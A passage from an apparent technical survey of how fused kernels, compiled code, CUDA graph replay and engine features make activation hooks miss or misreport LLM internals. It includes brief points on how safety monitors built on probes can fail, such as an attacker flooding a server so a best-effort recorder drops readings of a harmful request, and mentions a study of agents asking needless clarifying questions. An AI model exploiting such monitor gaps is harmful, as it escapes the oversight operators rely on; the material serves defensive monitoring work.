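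Recomputing takes less work when the researcher needs only part of the grid. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a safety filter for robots that uses a single attention map, which links the model's planned actions to parts of a camera image. The system leaves the fused kernel unchanged, uses hooks to save the inputs to the attention modules, and recomputes only the block of weights it needs. According to the paper, the added work is negligible compared with the model's full run.

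Blum and colleagues measured a heavier workload, Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens. Recomputing the attention scores raised the average time between output tokens by 22.7% and cut throughput by 19.9%. Much of the slowdown comes from writing the recomputed scores to memory, which FlashAttention is designed to avoid.

If $L$ is saved, a researcher can compute a single attention weight from one query and one key. Otherwise, they need every key in the row to work out the normalising sum, which takes much more computation. In the worked example, the first score is 2 and $L$ is 3.440, so the weight is $e^{2 - 3.440} = 0.237$, and the researcher doesn't need the other three scores to calculate it.

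To get the right answer, the researcher also has to repeat every step the kernel applied, including the rotation for position, the scaling and the mask. Some models add less familiar steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use attention sinks, which add a learned term to the softmax's denominator so that a head can leave some of its attention unassigned. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* says SDPA cannot run these models because of the sinks.

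If the query in the worked example had a sink with a score of 2, the normalising sum would rise from 1.553 to 1.921, and the four weights would become 0.192, 0.070, 0.521 and 0.026. Someone who left out the sink would overstate every weight by 24%. Checking that each row sums to one would not reveal the mistake, because the four weights sum to one only when the sink is left out, and the correct sum is 0.808. A better test is to multiply the recomputed weights by the values and compare the result with the output that the kernel stored.

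*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes kernels that round queries and keys to a 4-bit format before comparing them. A researcher who saves the vectors before this rounding will compute attention weights that differ from the ones the model used. During training, the kernels pass the rounded vectors, their scaling factors and the softmax's normalising value to the backward pass. A researcher would want to save these values.

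### Exporting weights from the kernel

The remaining option is to change the kernel so that it writes out some of the weights as it runs. Blum and colleagues did this with FlashInspect, the part of Origami that handles attention. FlashInspect keeps only weights above a threshold $\tau$ that the user sets.

The kernel cannot apply the threshold directly, because it does not have the final weights until the last block. It therefore compares each key's share of the attention so far with the threshold:

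$$\frac{e^{s_j - m_b}}{l_b} \ge \tau$$

Later blocks can only add to the total, so a key's share can only fall. A key whose share is already below the threshold will stay below it, so the kernel can safely drop it. Some of the remaining keys will fall below the threshold later, so a second kernel computes the final weights from $L$ and removes those keys.

The worked example uses a threshold of 0.1. The first two keys enter the list with shares of 0.731 and 0.269. In the second block, the third key enters with 0.644, and the fourth, at 0.032, is left out. The second kernel then computes the final weights. It keeps the first key at 0.237 and the third at 0.644, and drops the second, which has fallen to 0.087. The final list leaves out 12% of the attention.

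A key with a small weight can still noticeably affect the output. The fourth key gets 3% of the attention, but its value is 4, so it contributes 0.128 of the 1.653 total, or 8%. The threshold depends only on the weight, so FlashInspect drops this key whatever its value is.

The threshold keeps the list short because a row's weights sum to at most one, so no more than ten can reach 0.1, even in a prompt of 16,000 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of that length, FlashInspect raised the time between output tokens by 4.9% and cut throughput by 5.2%. Recomputation added about 4.6 times as much latency and lost about 3.8 times as much throughput. When no application needs the weights, Origami runs at the same speed as ordinary FlashAttention.

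The candidate list has a fixed size, 16 times the maximum number of final entries. Scores that rise steadily along the prompt could fill it, because each new block would briefly hold the highest shares. Origami then marks the output as incomplete, although Blum and colleagues never saw this happen in their tests. The flag covers only this overflow. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, each gets 0.05, so at a threshold of 0.1 FlashInspect returns an empty list and no flag.

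This matters for methods that add up many small weights. If each of 60 instruction tokens receives 1% of a head's attention, the instructions receive 60% in total, but the list contains none of them. Attention Tracker would measure no attention on the instructions and could raise a false alarm. The user can calculate how much attention is missing by subtracting the listed weights from one, but can't tell which tokens received it.

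An ordinary fused kernel can compute such a total exactly, without storing the grid, if it runs a second time with different values. If every instruction token has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, the attention output is the total weight on the instructions. In the worked example, values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would give 0.324, the combined weight of the first two keys.

Someone also has to write and maintain an exporting kernel for each system that needs one. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) explains that vLLM keeps attention in separate backends, most of which wrap outside libraries. The FlashAttention library has more than 70,000 lines of code. FlashInfer has 51,000 and also depends on proprietary binary files, which outsiders cannot easily modify. Ringlein and colleagues wrote their own kernel in Triton, a Python-based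 language, and it runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. An export would be easier to add to a kernel like that.

### Fused experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and its router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If $x_p$ is the input to the block at token $p$, $E_p$ is the set of chosen experts and $g_{pe}$ is the weight the router gives to expert $e$, the output is:

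$$m_p = \sum_{e \in E_p} g_{pe}\; \varphi\big(x_p W_{\text{in}}^{(e)}\big)\, W_{\text{out}}^{(e)}$$

The direct way to program a mixture-of-experts block is to make each expert a module, which lets hooks read each expert's input and output. This is slow because the GPU has to run many small matrix multiplications. Fast implementations stack the weights of all the experts into one tensor, group the tokens by expert, and process all the groups in one call. Individual experts then have no modules to hook, so hooks can read the block's input and its final sum, but not the activations inside each expert or the separate outputs that were summed.

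The only site Origami lists inside a mixture-of-experts block is the router's scores. Origami also exposes the block's input, so a researcher can recompute the rest by applying the weight matrices of the highest-scoring experts to that input. Experts that the router did not choose for a given token did not run on it, so their missing activations are not a blind spot.

Recomputing the router's choice is riskier than recomputing its scores, because a rounding difference that barely changes the scores can select a different expert. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1.900 and 1.895 both round to 1.898. If the second and third experts have those scores and the model uses the top two, the choice may depend on how the code breaks ties. A rerun that breaks the tie differently would give accurate activations for an expert that the original run never used. Saving the chosen experts' index numbers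 avoids this and takes only a few bytes per token.

In some systems, each expert also processes only a limited number of tokens per batch, and tokens over the limit skip that expert. A token's path then depends on other users' requests, so the researcher cannot recover it from that token's scores alone.

### Recurrent state in state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba do not compare each token with all earlier ones. Each layer keeps a fixed-size state that summarises the text so far, and updates it at every token. In simplified form, with input $x_t$, state $z_t$ and output $y_t$:

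$$z_t = A_t z_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t z_t$$

$A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ controls how the new input enters, and $C_t$ controls what the layer reads out. In Mamba, $B_t$, $C_t$ and the rate at which the old state fades all depend on the current token.

If each channel has 16 state entries and one output number, storing the state at every token would take 16 times as much memory as storing the output. The fused kernel avoids this by keeping the state on the chip while it works through the prompt and writing out only $y_t$. A hook on the layer therefore receives the layer's input and output but none of the states in between. The output alone is not enough to recover them, because many different sets of 16 numbers give the same $y_t$.

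When the prompt ends, the engine has to keep the final state to generate the next token, and it then overwrites that state at every step. A tool that copies the state between steps can record it for the tokens the model writes, but this does not help with the prompt.

Values that a fused kernel doesn't store are easier to recover in a transformer than in a state-space model. A transformer's cache holds the keys of all earlier tokens until the request ends, so a tool can recompute the attention weights for any new query from what is already in memory. A state-space layer keeps only its latest state, so to recover an earlier one, a tool has to run the update forwards from saved inputs.

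Running the recurrence backwards to recover earlier states does not work in practice, because rounding errors grow. For a state with one entry, where $z_t = 0.5\,z_{t-1} + x_t$, the inputs 1, 0, 2 and 4 give the states 1, 0.5, 2.25 and 5.125. The last state and its input give the previous state, since $(5.125 - 4)/0.5 = 2.25$. But each backward step divides by 0.5, which doubles any rounding error. After 20 tokens, the error is about a million times larger.

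Running forwards from the first token is reliable but slow for a long text. Some kernels process the prompt in chunks and store the state at each boundary. If a tool saves those states, the researcher can start from the nearest earlier one.

Ringlein and colleagues note that, in one of its modes, vLLM replays most layers as CUDA graphs but runs attention and Mamba layers outside them. Python code can then run before and after those layers, but it still cannot reach the state inside the kernel.

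Anyone with the model's exact weights can recompute every value in the table below from the saved data in the second column.

| Value inside the kernel | What to save | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One attention score | the query and key, as the kernel received them | wrong scaling, or rounding inside the kernel |
| One attention weight | the same two vectors and $L$ | the engine may discard $L$ |
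| A full row of attention weights | one query, and the keys of all tokens up to it | a missing mask or attention sink |
| Activations inside an expert | the block's input and the chosen experts' index numbers | without the index numbers, a near-tie can select the wrong expert |
| State of a state-space layer | a starting state, and the layer's input at every token after it | one missing input makes later states wrong |

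## Compiled and replayed code in which hooks do not run

A researcher can attach a hook to the right module and still record nothing, even if the GPU stores the value the hook is meant to read. This can happen when the system compiles the model's Python code into a different program or replays recorded GPU operations instead of running the code.

### How torch.compile works

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, does its main work when the program first calls the compiled model. Its front end, TorchDynamo, goes through the Python code one instruction at a time and works out what each would do, without computing real values. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) describes the result as a graph with one node for each tensor operation. TorchDynamo also traces the code that PyTorch runs around `forward`, so if a module already has a hook, the hook's operations go into the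 graph too.

The graph is valid only for calls that resemble the first one, so TorchDynamo saves a list of conditions called guards. In an example from PyTorch's *Inside torch.compile Guards* (2025), some guards require the input to be a 32-bit tensor on the CPU with four rows and eight columns, and others check global settings such as the default device.

The rest of the compiler turns the graph into kernels and fuses operations where it can. Before each later call, PyTorch checks the guards. If one fails, it traces the code again and keeps the new compiled version alongside the old one. If they all pass, it runs the compiled program without going through the model's Python code again, so it never reaches the lines that check for hooks.

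Many hooks append a tensor to a Python list, which is not a tensor operation. TorchDynamo records such changes during tracing and applies them after the compiled graph has run. A hook that was in place before compilation can therefore still fill its list, but the entries are all added at the end. A setting in PyTorch's configuration file, intended only for exporting models, turns this step off, and the list would then stay empty.

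Late recording can also produce wrong values. Users can give PyTorch a list of logging functions to postpone until the compiled code has finished. If the model has overwritten a tensor by then, the log will contain the new value instead of the one the researcher wanted.

### A hook added after compiling

The following program compiles a small model, runs it once, adds a hook to the first layer, and runs it again.

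```python
import torch
from torch import nn

model = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(4, 8), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(8, 2))
fast = torch.compile(model)
x = torch.randn(3, 4)
seen = []

def save(module, args, output):
    seen.append(output.detach())

fast(x)                                # traces and compiles the model
model[0].register_forward_hook(save)   # adds the hook
fast(x)                                # runs the stored program
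print(len(seen))                       # 0

model(x)                               # runs the ordinary Python code
print(len(seen))                       # 1
```

The hook is valid, as the last two lines show. The second call to `fast` doesn't run it because the input has the same shape and type as before, so every guard passes and PyTorch reuses the program it compiled before the hook was added.

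PyTorch could avoid this by adding guards for hooks, but versions of its documentation differ on whether it does. According to Constable's *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (2023), in the PyTorch 2.14 documentation, the setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` is on by default, so PyTorch creates no guards for hooks and misses any change to them after compilation. The page for version 2.8 gives the same default. But according to Constable's *PyTorch 2.0 nn.Module Support*, a version of the page kept in Android's source repository, guards detect added and removed hooks and trigger a recompilation. A preview of PyTorch's website from April 2025 has the same text.

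The code agrees with the 2.14 page. A copy of PyTorch's configuration file from July 2026 turns the setting on and marks it as unsafe. According to the comment beside it, TorchDynamo "will execute whichever version you first compiled". Researchers should therefore assume that PyTorch does not check for hook changes unless they turn the setting off. They should also run a test like the one above on the module they plan to hook, because the guards can differ between module types and between versions.

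PyTorch's developers knew about the risk when they chose this default. PyTorch's *Add dynamo config skip_nnmodule_hook_guards (#97830)* first added the setting for people who never use hooks and want to avoid the overhead of checking for them. *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default (#98371)* then turned it on for everyone, while acknowledging that this left "silent correctness issues". After that change, PyTorch warned users who registered a hook before compiling, which is the safe order, but not those who registered one afterwards, because it had no way to detect this.

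Removing a hook after compilation can cause a worse error than adding one, because the compiled program still contains the hook's operations. Suppose a researcher compiles a model with a steering hook, measures its behaviour, then removes the hook and measures again. Both measurements come from a steered model, so the researcher would see no difference and could conclude that steering has no effect.

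A late hook may also start working partway through an experiment. If the program above next called `fast` with five rows instead of three, the guard on the input's size would fail, and PyTorch would trace the model again and include the hook. In a language model, a prompt of a new length can have the same effect. The record would then lack the first few prompts but show no other sign of a problem. By default, PyTorch keeps at most eight compiled versions of a function. Once it reaches that limit, it runs any input that needs a new version in ordinary Python, where late hooks work.

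The simplest precaution is to attach all hooks before the first call and leave them unchanged. Researchers who need to change hooks can set `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` before compiling, which makes every call a little slower. They should also check that nobody has removed the guards in another way. PyTorch's *torch.compiler.skip_guard_on_all_nn_modules_unsafe* describes an option that drops the guards on all modules for speed, probably including those on hooks.

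### Code that the compiler cannot capture

Some Python code depends on values that TorchDynamo doesn't have while it traces. The most common example is a branch that depends on the data:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    h = self.encoder(x)
    if h.norm() > 10:
        h = self.rescale(h)
    return self.decoder(h)
```

TorchDynamo cannot determine in advance whether the norm will exceed 10, so it compiles the code up to the `if`, returns to ordinary Python to choose the branch, and starts a new graph for the code that follows. This interruption is called a graph break. If the first input has a norm of 4, the first graph contains the encoder and the comparison, and the second contains only the decoder. Neither contains `rescale`, which TorchDynamo won't trace until an input takes the other branch.

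This affects tools that read the captured graph instead of using hooks, for example to list every operation in a model. A tool that reads only the first graph would miss the decoder. One that reads both graphs would still miss `rescale` and anything that Python computed during the break. An auditor who captures the graph with a few ordinary prompts could therefore miss code that runs only on unusual ones.

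The compiler also breaks the graph in cases other than data-dependent branches. By default, it does so when code turns a tensor into a Python number with `.item()` or calls an operation whose output size depends on the data, such as one that finds all the non-zero entries.

Hooks can also cause graph breaks. In *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user's hooks called C code and triggered a graph break warning. The user solved the problem by telling the compiler to skip the hooks, which then ran in ordinary Python. A reply suggested wrapping the C code as a custom PyTorch operation, which avoids the break and usually runs faster. Constable describes a similar case, in which the compiler treats a hard-to-trace module as a single operation. A hook on such a module forces it to run outside the graph, so the researcher gets the reading but the model may run much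 more slowly.

Graph breaks can make late hooks work on some modules but not on others. In the example above, suppose the first input skips `rescale` and the researcher then adds hooks to both `encoder` and `rescale`. The hook on `encoder` doesn't run because that module is already compiled. When an input first reaches `rescale`, TorchDynamo traces that module and includes its hook. A reading from one module therefore doesn't show that the hooks on the others are running.

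Other modes stop with an error when they cannot capture the whole model. With `fullgraph=True`, `torch.compile` raises an error at the first graph break. `torch.export`, which saves a model as a single graph for use outside its original Python program, also rejects an ordinary branch on a tensor's value. The developer has to rewrite the branch, for example with `torch.cond`, which puts both paths in the graph. These errors protect against missing code but not missing hooks. With `fullgraph=True`, the earlier program would still print 0 after its second compiled call.

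The compiler can also fail because of bugs. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* collected 123 confirmed TorchDynamo bugs from reports filed between June 2024 and June 2025. Most users may never encounter one, but there are enough to justify repeating a hook test after each PyTorch upgrade.

### CUDA graph replay

Even with a compiled model, the CPU normally has to launch each kernel separately. Generating one token can take hundreds of short kernels, and launching them may take longer than the arithmetic. A CUDA graph removes most of this delay. To create one, the engine runs the model once while the GPU's software records every operation and the memory addresses it uses. After that, a single command repeats the whole sequence.

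vLLM normally makes these recordings at startup, before the server accepts requests, by running the model on made-up inputs. When real requests arrive, it replays the recordings and, in the words of Ringlein and colleagues, "the actual code is no longer executed". A hook that a researcher attaches after startup will therefore never run during replay.

If the hook is already in place when recording starts, the result depends on what the hook does. A CUDA graph stores GPU operations but no Python, which explains the results in the table.

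| What the hook does | During recording | During each replay |
|---|---|---|
| adds one to a Python counter | the counter goes up | nothing |
| appends the output tensor to a Python list | the list gains an entry | no new entry, but the GPU can overwrite the old one |
| copies the tensor to the CPU and waits for it | recording normally fails with an error | no replay |
| copies the tensor to a fixed place in GPU memory | the copy becomes part of the graph | the GPU repeats the copy |

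The first two hooks are the most misleading because they leave evidence that they ran. The counter went up on made-up inputs, and the list has one entry however many tokens the model has generated. A researcher who checks only that the counter is above zero, or that the list contains a tensor of the right shape, will wrongly conclude that the hook works.

### The cost of eager execution

The usual remedy is to return to eager execution. In vLLM, a single setting turns off both compilation and CUDA graphs.

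Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, measured how a runtime safety filter affects server throughput. The filter uses probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B to decide whether to refuse a request. With a Python hook and eager execution, the server kept 35% to 49% of its normal throughput, so an operator would need two to three times as many GPUs for the same traffic. When they moved activation capture inside the CUDA graph and ran the filter on the GPU, the server kept at least 96.4%.

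Like eager execution, analysing activations on the CPU can slow a model down, even when capturing them adds little delay. Zhang and colleagues also tested filters that read individual features from a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder, two methods that rewrite an activation as a combination of simpler features. When the CPU evaluated the features, throughput fell to 22% and 17% of normal, because the GPU had to wait each time the CPU requested a value.

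Yu and colleagues measured the two sources of slowdown separately in an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. Their library, DMI-Lib, normally added 5% to the time for generating a token. When they replaced its GPU-side capture with Python callbacks, the increase was 64%. Almost 95% of that 64% came from slower computation, because the engine's optimisations were lost, and only about 5% came from moving data off the GPU.

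For offline research, the slowdown from eager execution may be acceptable. Eager execution needs no special tools, and a researcher with a few hundred prompts can wait longer. The wait becomes a problem in larger experiments. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test that generated 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model while recording one layer. The plug-in was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording, but 8 times faster than Hugging Face's library with hooks and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. Its developers had tuned it on the same computers they used for the test. Much of the gap also comes from the speed of vLLM itself, so these ratios don't measure the slowdown from hooks alone.

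### Capture inside the graph

A better solution, suggested by the last row of the table above, is to make the capture itself a GPU operation that writes to a fixed address. The recording then includes the capture, and every replay repeats it without needing to run Python.

Zhang and colleagues built their filter this way. After vLLM loads the weights, their software replaces the chosen module's `forward` with a version that first copies the activations to a fixed buffer. vLLM also caches compiled code, so it could load a program compiled before the capture was added, and the filter would receive nothing. To prevent this, they made the capture settings part of the key that vLLM uses to look up compiled code. The software also checks for each request that the capture ran.

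Ko and colleagues took the same approach in version 1 of vLLM Hook. By default, the plug-in builds its capture and steering operations into vLLM's CUDA graphs. It can still install ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these run only in eager mode.

DMI-Lib is designed to capture many more values at once. Each of its HookPoints starts the following process:

1. A GPU kernel copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a fixed region of GPU memory that the library reuses in a circle.
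2. The kernel writes a short note, with the data's position and length, to a second ring buffer that the CPU can read cheaply.
3. A CPU thread watches for these notes and copies the data to ordinary memory in batches, while the GPU continues with the model.
4. The CPU matches each piece of data with a label that it prepared before the step. The label gives the request, the tokens, and the tensor's shape and type.
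5. The library rebuilds the tensors and can save them in a database.

The fourth step matches data to labels in order, so the first piece of data gets the first label. This works because the HookPoints that will run, and their sequence, are known in advance. If the data and label queues ever became misaligned, correct values would get the wrong labels.

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with seven recording points in every layer. In Hugging Face's library, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time. Recording the same data added 34% to 60% with PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% with NNsight. In vLLM, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, this time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

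In the vLLM tests, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds to arrive with vLLM Hook, even at one request per second, compared with 12 to 34 without recording. But Yu and colleagues tested version 0, which blocked CUDA graph replay and made the GPU wait for every copy. Version 1 keeps the graphs, so the results no longer show how the two tools differ. Ko and colleagues describe the new version's overhead as small but give no figure.

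In-graph capture is less flexible than an ordinary hook because the user has to choose what to capture before the engine records its graphs. DMI-Lib leaves unselected HookPoints out of the graph, so they add no overhead. If an operator notices strange behaviour and wants a value from another layer, the engine has to record new graphs first, and the activations from the original incident are lost unless someone can recompute them.

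### Dropping readings under load

A larger buffer helps when recording briefly overloads the connection between the GPU and the CPU. If the overload continues, the system has to either slow the model down or discard data, and DMI-Lib lets the user choose which.

By default, the library keeps all the data and makes the model wait when the buffer runs low on space. A best-effort policy instead lets the model continue and stops recording some requests. In a test with every recording point switched on, the default policy added 692% to the running time, while the best-effort policy added 56%.

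Users of the best-effort policy can choose which requests to drop. One option drops the newest requests in the batch first, so the library can finish recording the older ones. The other protects requests that match a pattern, such as a certain opening phrase, and drops the rest first. Before each step, the CPU writes a list of the requests to keep for the copying kernel to read, so the CUDA graph doesn't change.

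Both options leave a biased sample. Dropping the newest requests removes readings from the busiest periods, and an attacker might exploit this by flooding the server and then sending a harmful request. Because the library makes the choice again at every step, a request could have readings for some tokens but not for others. For research on typical prompts, a random sample would be easier to interpret. A safety monitor needs a rule for the requests it could not observe, such as withholding the response.

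### Other engine features that affect readings

An engine can also skip part of the model's computation, split it up, or compute more than the final text requires. A hook's record can then be incomplete or confusing even if the hook runs every time.

Prefix caching keeps hooks from receiving activations for tokens the engine has already processed. When several prompts begin with the same text, the engine computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them. Suppose a chatbot has 2,000 tokens of instructions and a user asks a 50-token question. If the instructions are already in the cache, the engine computes only the 50 new tokens, and a hook receives 50 vectors instead of 2,050. A probe meant to average over the whole prompt would then include the instructions for the first user but leave them out for later users.

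Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. vLLM's built-in tool for extracting hidden states, available since version 0.18, instead adds a fake draft model and stores the hidden states in that model's own cache, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. The engine manages this cache like the one for keys and values, so it can reuse the hidden states along with the keys and values.

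Like the export feature in version 0.17, this vLLM tool covers only the prompt, so anyone using it to study a response has to submit the finished text as a new prompt. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, from the team behind DMI-Lib, compares the tool with DMI-Lib on Qwen3-4B. The vLLM tool captured 37 tensors per request, all of them hidden states. DMI-Lib captured about 438 tensors on every pass through the model, including the passes that generate new tokens.

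**Chunked prefill** splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them in separate steps, so one long request doesn't hold up the others. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a 10,000-token prompt takes five steps, so a hook runs five times. A tool that saves only its latest reading would keep activations for only the last 1,808 tokens, or 18% of the prompt. The saved tensor would look normal because nothing in it shows that four others came before.

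**Speculative decoding** produces more readings than there are tokens in the output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts two out of four, a hook on the large model still receives vectors for the two it rejected. A tool that saves everything would include readings for text the user never saw, and every later reading would be two places off. Zhang and colleagues' software does not start when speculative decoding is on. vLLM's scheduler causes a related problem because it often runs past the end of a response before it stops. The *vLLM-Lens* plug-in trims the surplus activations.

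**Continuous batching** reshuffles users' requests at every step, so a request's activations can move to a different row, and a new request can take over the row of a finished one. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that stores its evidence by row and doesn't clear it when a new request arrives. The activations were accurate, but the filter assigned them to the wrong request. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. In 878 of those, the faulty filter released a response to a harmful prompt that the correct filter had refused.

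**Splitting a model across GPUs** with tensor parallelism divides the work within each layer. With four GPUs, each typically computes a quarter of the attention heads and a quarter of the MLP activations, so a hook on one GPU misses the other three quarters. For the MLP output, each GPU first produces a full-length vector that contains only part of the sum, and the GPUs then add their vectors together. A reading taken before that addition has the wrong values, but the error is harder to notice because the shape is correct.

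After the addition, every GPU has the same residual stream, so the *vLLM-Lens* plug-in records it on only one of them to avoid storing duplicates. To steer a model, the plug-in has to change the stream on all of them. DMI-Lib covers values that differ between GPUs by running a recorder on each one and labelling every piece, so that users can join the pieces later. On Qwen3-14B, this added 1.7% to 3.3% to the running time.

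Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers. A script that hooks every module it finds on one GPU will miss the layers on the others and finish without an error.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls earlier interpretability methods "fundamentally incompatible" with tensor-parallel inference and presents a system for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Current tools work on much larger models. *vLLM-Lens* reports running three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, across four machines. The full evaluation of 371 samples took less than five minutes.

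## When the inspected copy differs from the model that ran

A hook can run every time and return complete tensors but still misrepresent a model. This happens when the researcher attaches it to a copy whose internal values differ from those of the model that produced the behaviour. The copy may run rewritten code, use altered weights, or round numbers differently. Its output may be close or identical to the original's, so a user who looks only at the text will see nothing wrong.

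### Rewritten models

For years, TransformerLens loaded each model's weights into its own single transformer, `HookedTransformer`, which had hooks at every step, instead of running the model's original code. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, the advantage was that users could run the same interpretability code on another model just by changing the model's name.

The drawback was that someone had to express every new architecture in terms of the shared one. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the library's April 2026 release, Larson (2026) explains why the maintainers gave up this approach. Each architecture took a lot of work, so support lagged behind the field, and any divergence from Hugging Face's version was "a latent source of bugs". Dumas similarly complains that custom implementations introduce a numerical mismatch with the original models.

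Version 3.0 instead keeps Hugging Face's code and wraps it in a layer called TransformerBridge. For each architecture, an adapter identifies the model's embedding, attention blocks and other modules, and attaches hooks with uniform names. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures, which cover about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families.

The new release includes tests that compare each adapter's output with Hugging Face's, but a model can be "supported" without anyone having tested it. The function that looks up a model reports support and testing status separately, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*.

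`HookedTransformer` still works in version 3, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Strictly speaking, findings from earlier studies that used it are about the rewritten models. Most of these findings probably also hold for the original models, but a reader cannot tell whether a particular one does from the model's name alone.

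### What the wrapper still recomputes

TransformerBridge still contains some rewritten code, but its basic attention component passes the input to Hugging Face's module and returns the result. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* explains that it does this to match the original output exactly. This leaves no place for a hook on the attention scores, because Hugging Face's module returns only the weights after the softmax.

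TransformerLens therefore uses a different attention component for models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. According to the module *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention*, this component recomputes attention step by step "so that all hook points fire at the correct computation stage". The component has hooks on the queries and keys before and after rotation, on the values, on the scores and on the final weights. A researcher who loads Llama through the bridge and records its attention scores is thus reading scores computed by TransformerLens's attention code inside Hugging Face's model.

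To match the original, this code has to reproduce details that vary between models. Some models share keys among heads, some normalise queries and keys, some limit the size of scores, and some let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens. A mistake in the window would have no effect on prompts shorter than the window, so a comparison on short prompts would miss it. The component's random input generator makes sequences of eight tokens by default.

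The order of the steps matters too. Some models encode position with ALiBi, which adds to each attention score a penalty that grows with the distance between tokens, instead of rotating vectors. One of the bridge's components adds this penalty before it scales the scores. Suppose the raw score is 8, the penalty is −1, and scaling divides by 8. Adding the penalty before scaling gives 0.875, while adding it afterward gives 0. Both orders produce a grid of the right shape, so a developer has to know which one the original model uses.

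An adapter can also leave a model's attention unwrapped, an option meant for unusual designs such as attention sinks. The model then runs its original attention code, presumably without hooks on its internal steps.

### Same output, different activations

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens also changed a model's weights by default when loading the model. The changes make the model easier to analyse and are meant to preserve its predictions, but they alter many of the values that hooks record.

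Most of them deal with LayerNorm, which GPT-2 applies whenever a block reads the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned scale, and adds a learned bias:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The block then multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. *further comments*, a note on the library's design, gives the algebra behind four changes.

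- The scale and bias of LayerNorm can move into the next matrix, because all of these steps are linear. The new matrix is $W' = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W$ and the new bias is $b' = b + \beta W$. LayerNorm then only subtracts the mean and divides.
- Every block subtracts the stream's mean before using it, so the mean never affects the result. The software removes it in advance by centring the weights that write to the stream.
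- Adding the same number to every output score leaves the softmax unchanged. The software therefore shifts the final matrix so that the scores average zero. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, and the probabilities stay at 87%, 12% and 2%.
- Attention weights sum to one, so a constant bias in a head's values adds the same amount to its output whatever the head attends to. The software moves this bias out of the values and into the attention block's output bias.

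In this example, the stream has four entries and the LayerNorm scales are 2, 1, 1 and 3. All biases are zero, and a neuron in the next block has weights 3, 1, 2 and 1.

| | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 2, −2, 2, −2 |
| After LayerNorm | 2, −1, 1, −3 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Neuron's weights | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 3, −2, −1, 0 |
| Neuron's input | 4 | 4 |

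In the original, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the stream becomes 1, −1, 1, −1 before scaling. The software gets the processed weights by multiplying the neuron's weights by the scales, which gives 6, 1, 2 and 3, and then subtracting their average, 3. Subtracting the same number from every weight doesn't change the weighted sum, because the normalized stream has a mean of zero.

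The neuron receives 4 either way, and the model makes the same predictions. Suppose a researcher trained a probe on the original model. The probe adds the first two entries of the stream and raises an alarm if the sum is above 5. The sum is 8 in the original and 0 in the processed copy, so the alarm doesn't sound on the copy. Comparing the two models' predictions would not reveal the problem.

Whether the output stays the same depends on the architecture. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so the mean affects the result. If the example used RMSNorm, the neuron's input would be 12.5 with the original weights and 4 after centring. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users who fold RMSNorm into the next matrix should turn off the options that fold biases and centre weights.

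Moving the value biases also relies on the attention weights summing to one. In a model with attention sinks, such as gpt-oss, they sum to less, so moving the whole bias would add too much to the output unless the software corrected for it.

TransformerBridge leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. Because the old hook names still work, a researcher can update the line of a script that loads the model, run the script without an error, and get different values under the same hook name.

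The right setting depends on the method. TransformerLens has a function that finds a given token's direction in the residual stream. Its documentation warns that the results will be misleading unless LayerNorm is folded into the weights. A probe or a set of features trained on the original values needs the opposite setting.

### Two faults in one study

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) encountered both a faulty rewrite and a mismatch caused by weight processing. They studied why AI agents ask clarifying questions when the request is already clear, such as asking which draft to send when only one fits the description. They trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token, then changed those activations to see whether the agent would act instead of asking.

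The researchers' first copy of OLMo-3-7B was a port that left one of the attention weights unfilled. It ran, but different prompts gave bit-for-bit identical activations at the last token, as expected if attention contributed nothing. Each prompt ended with the same formatting token, and only attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, so without it the vector at the last position is the same whatever the user asked.

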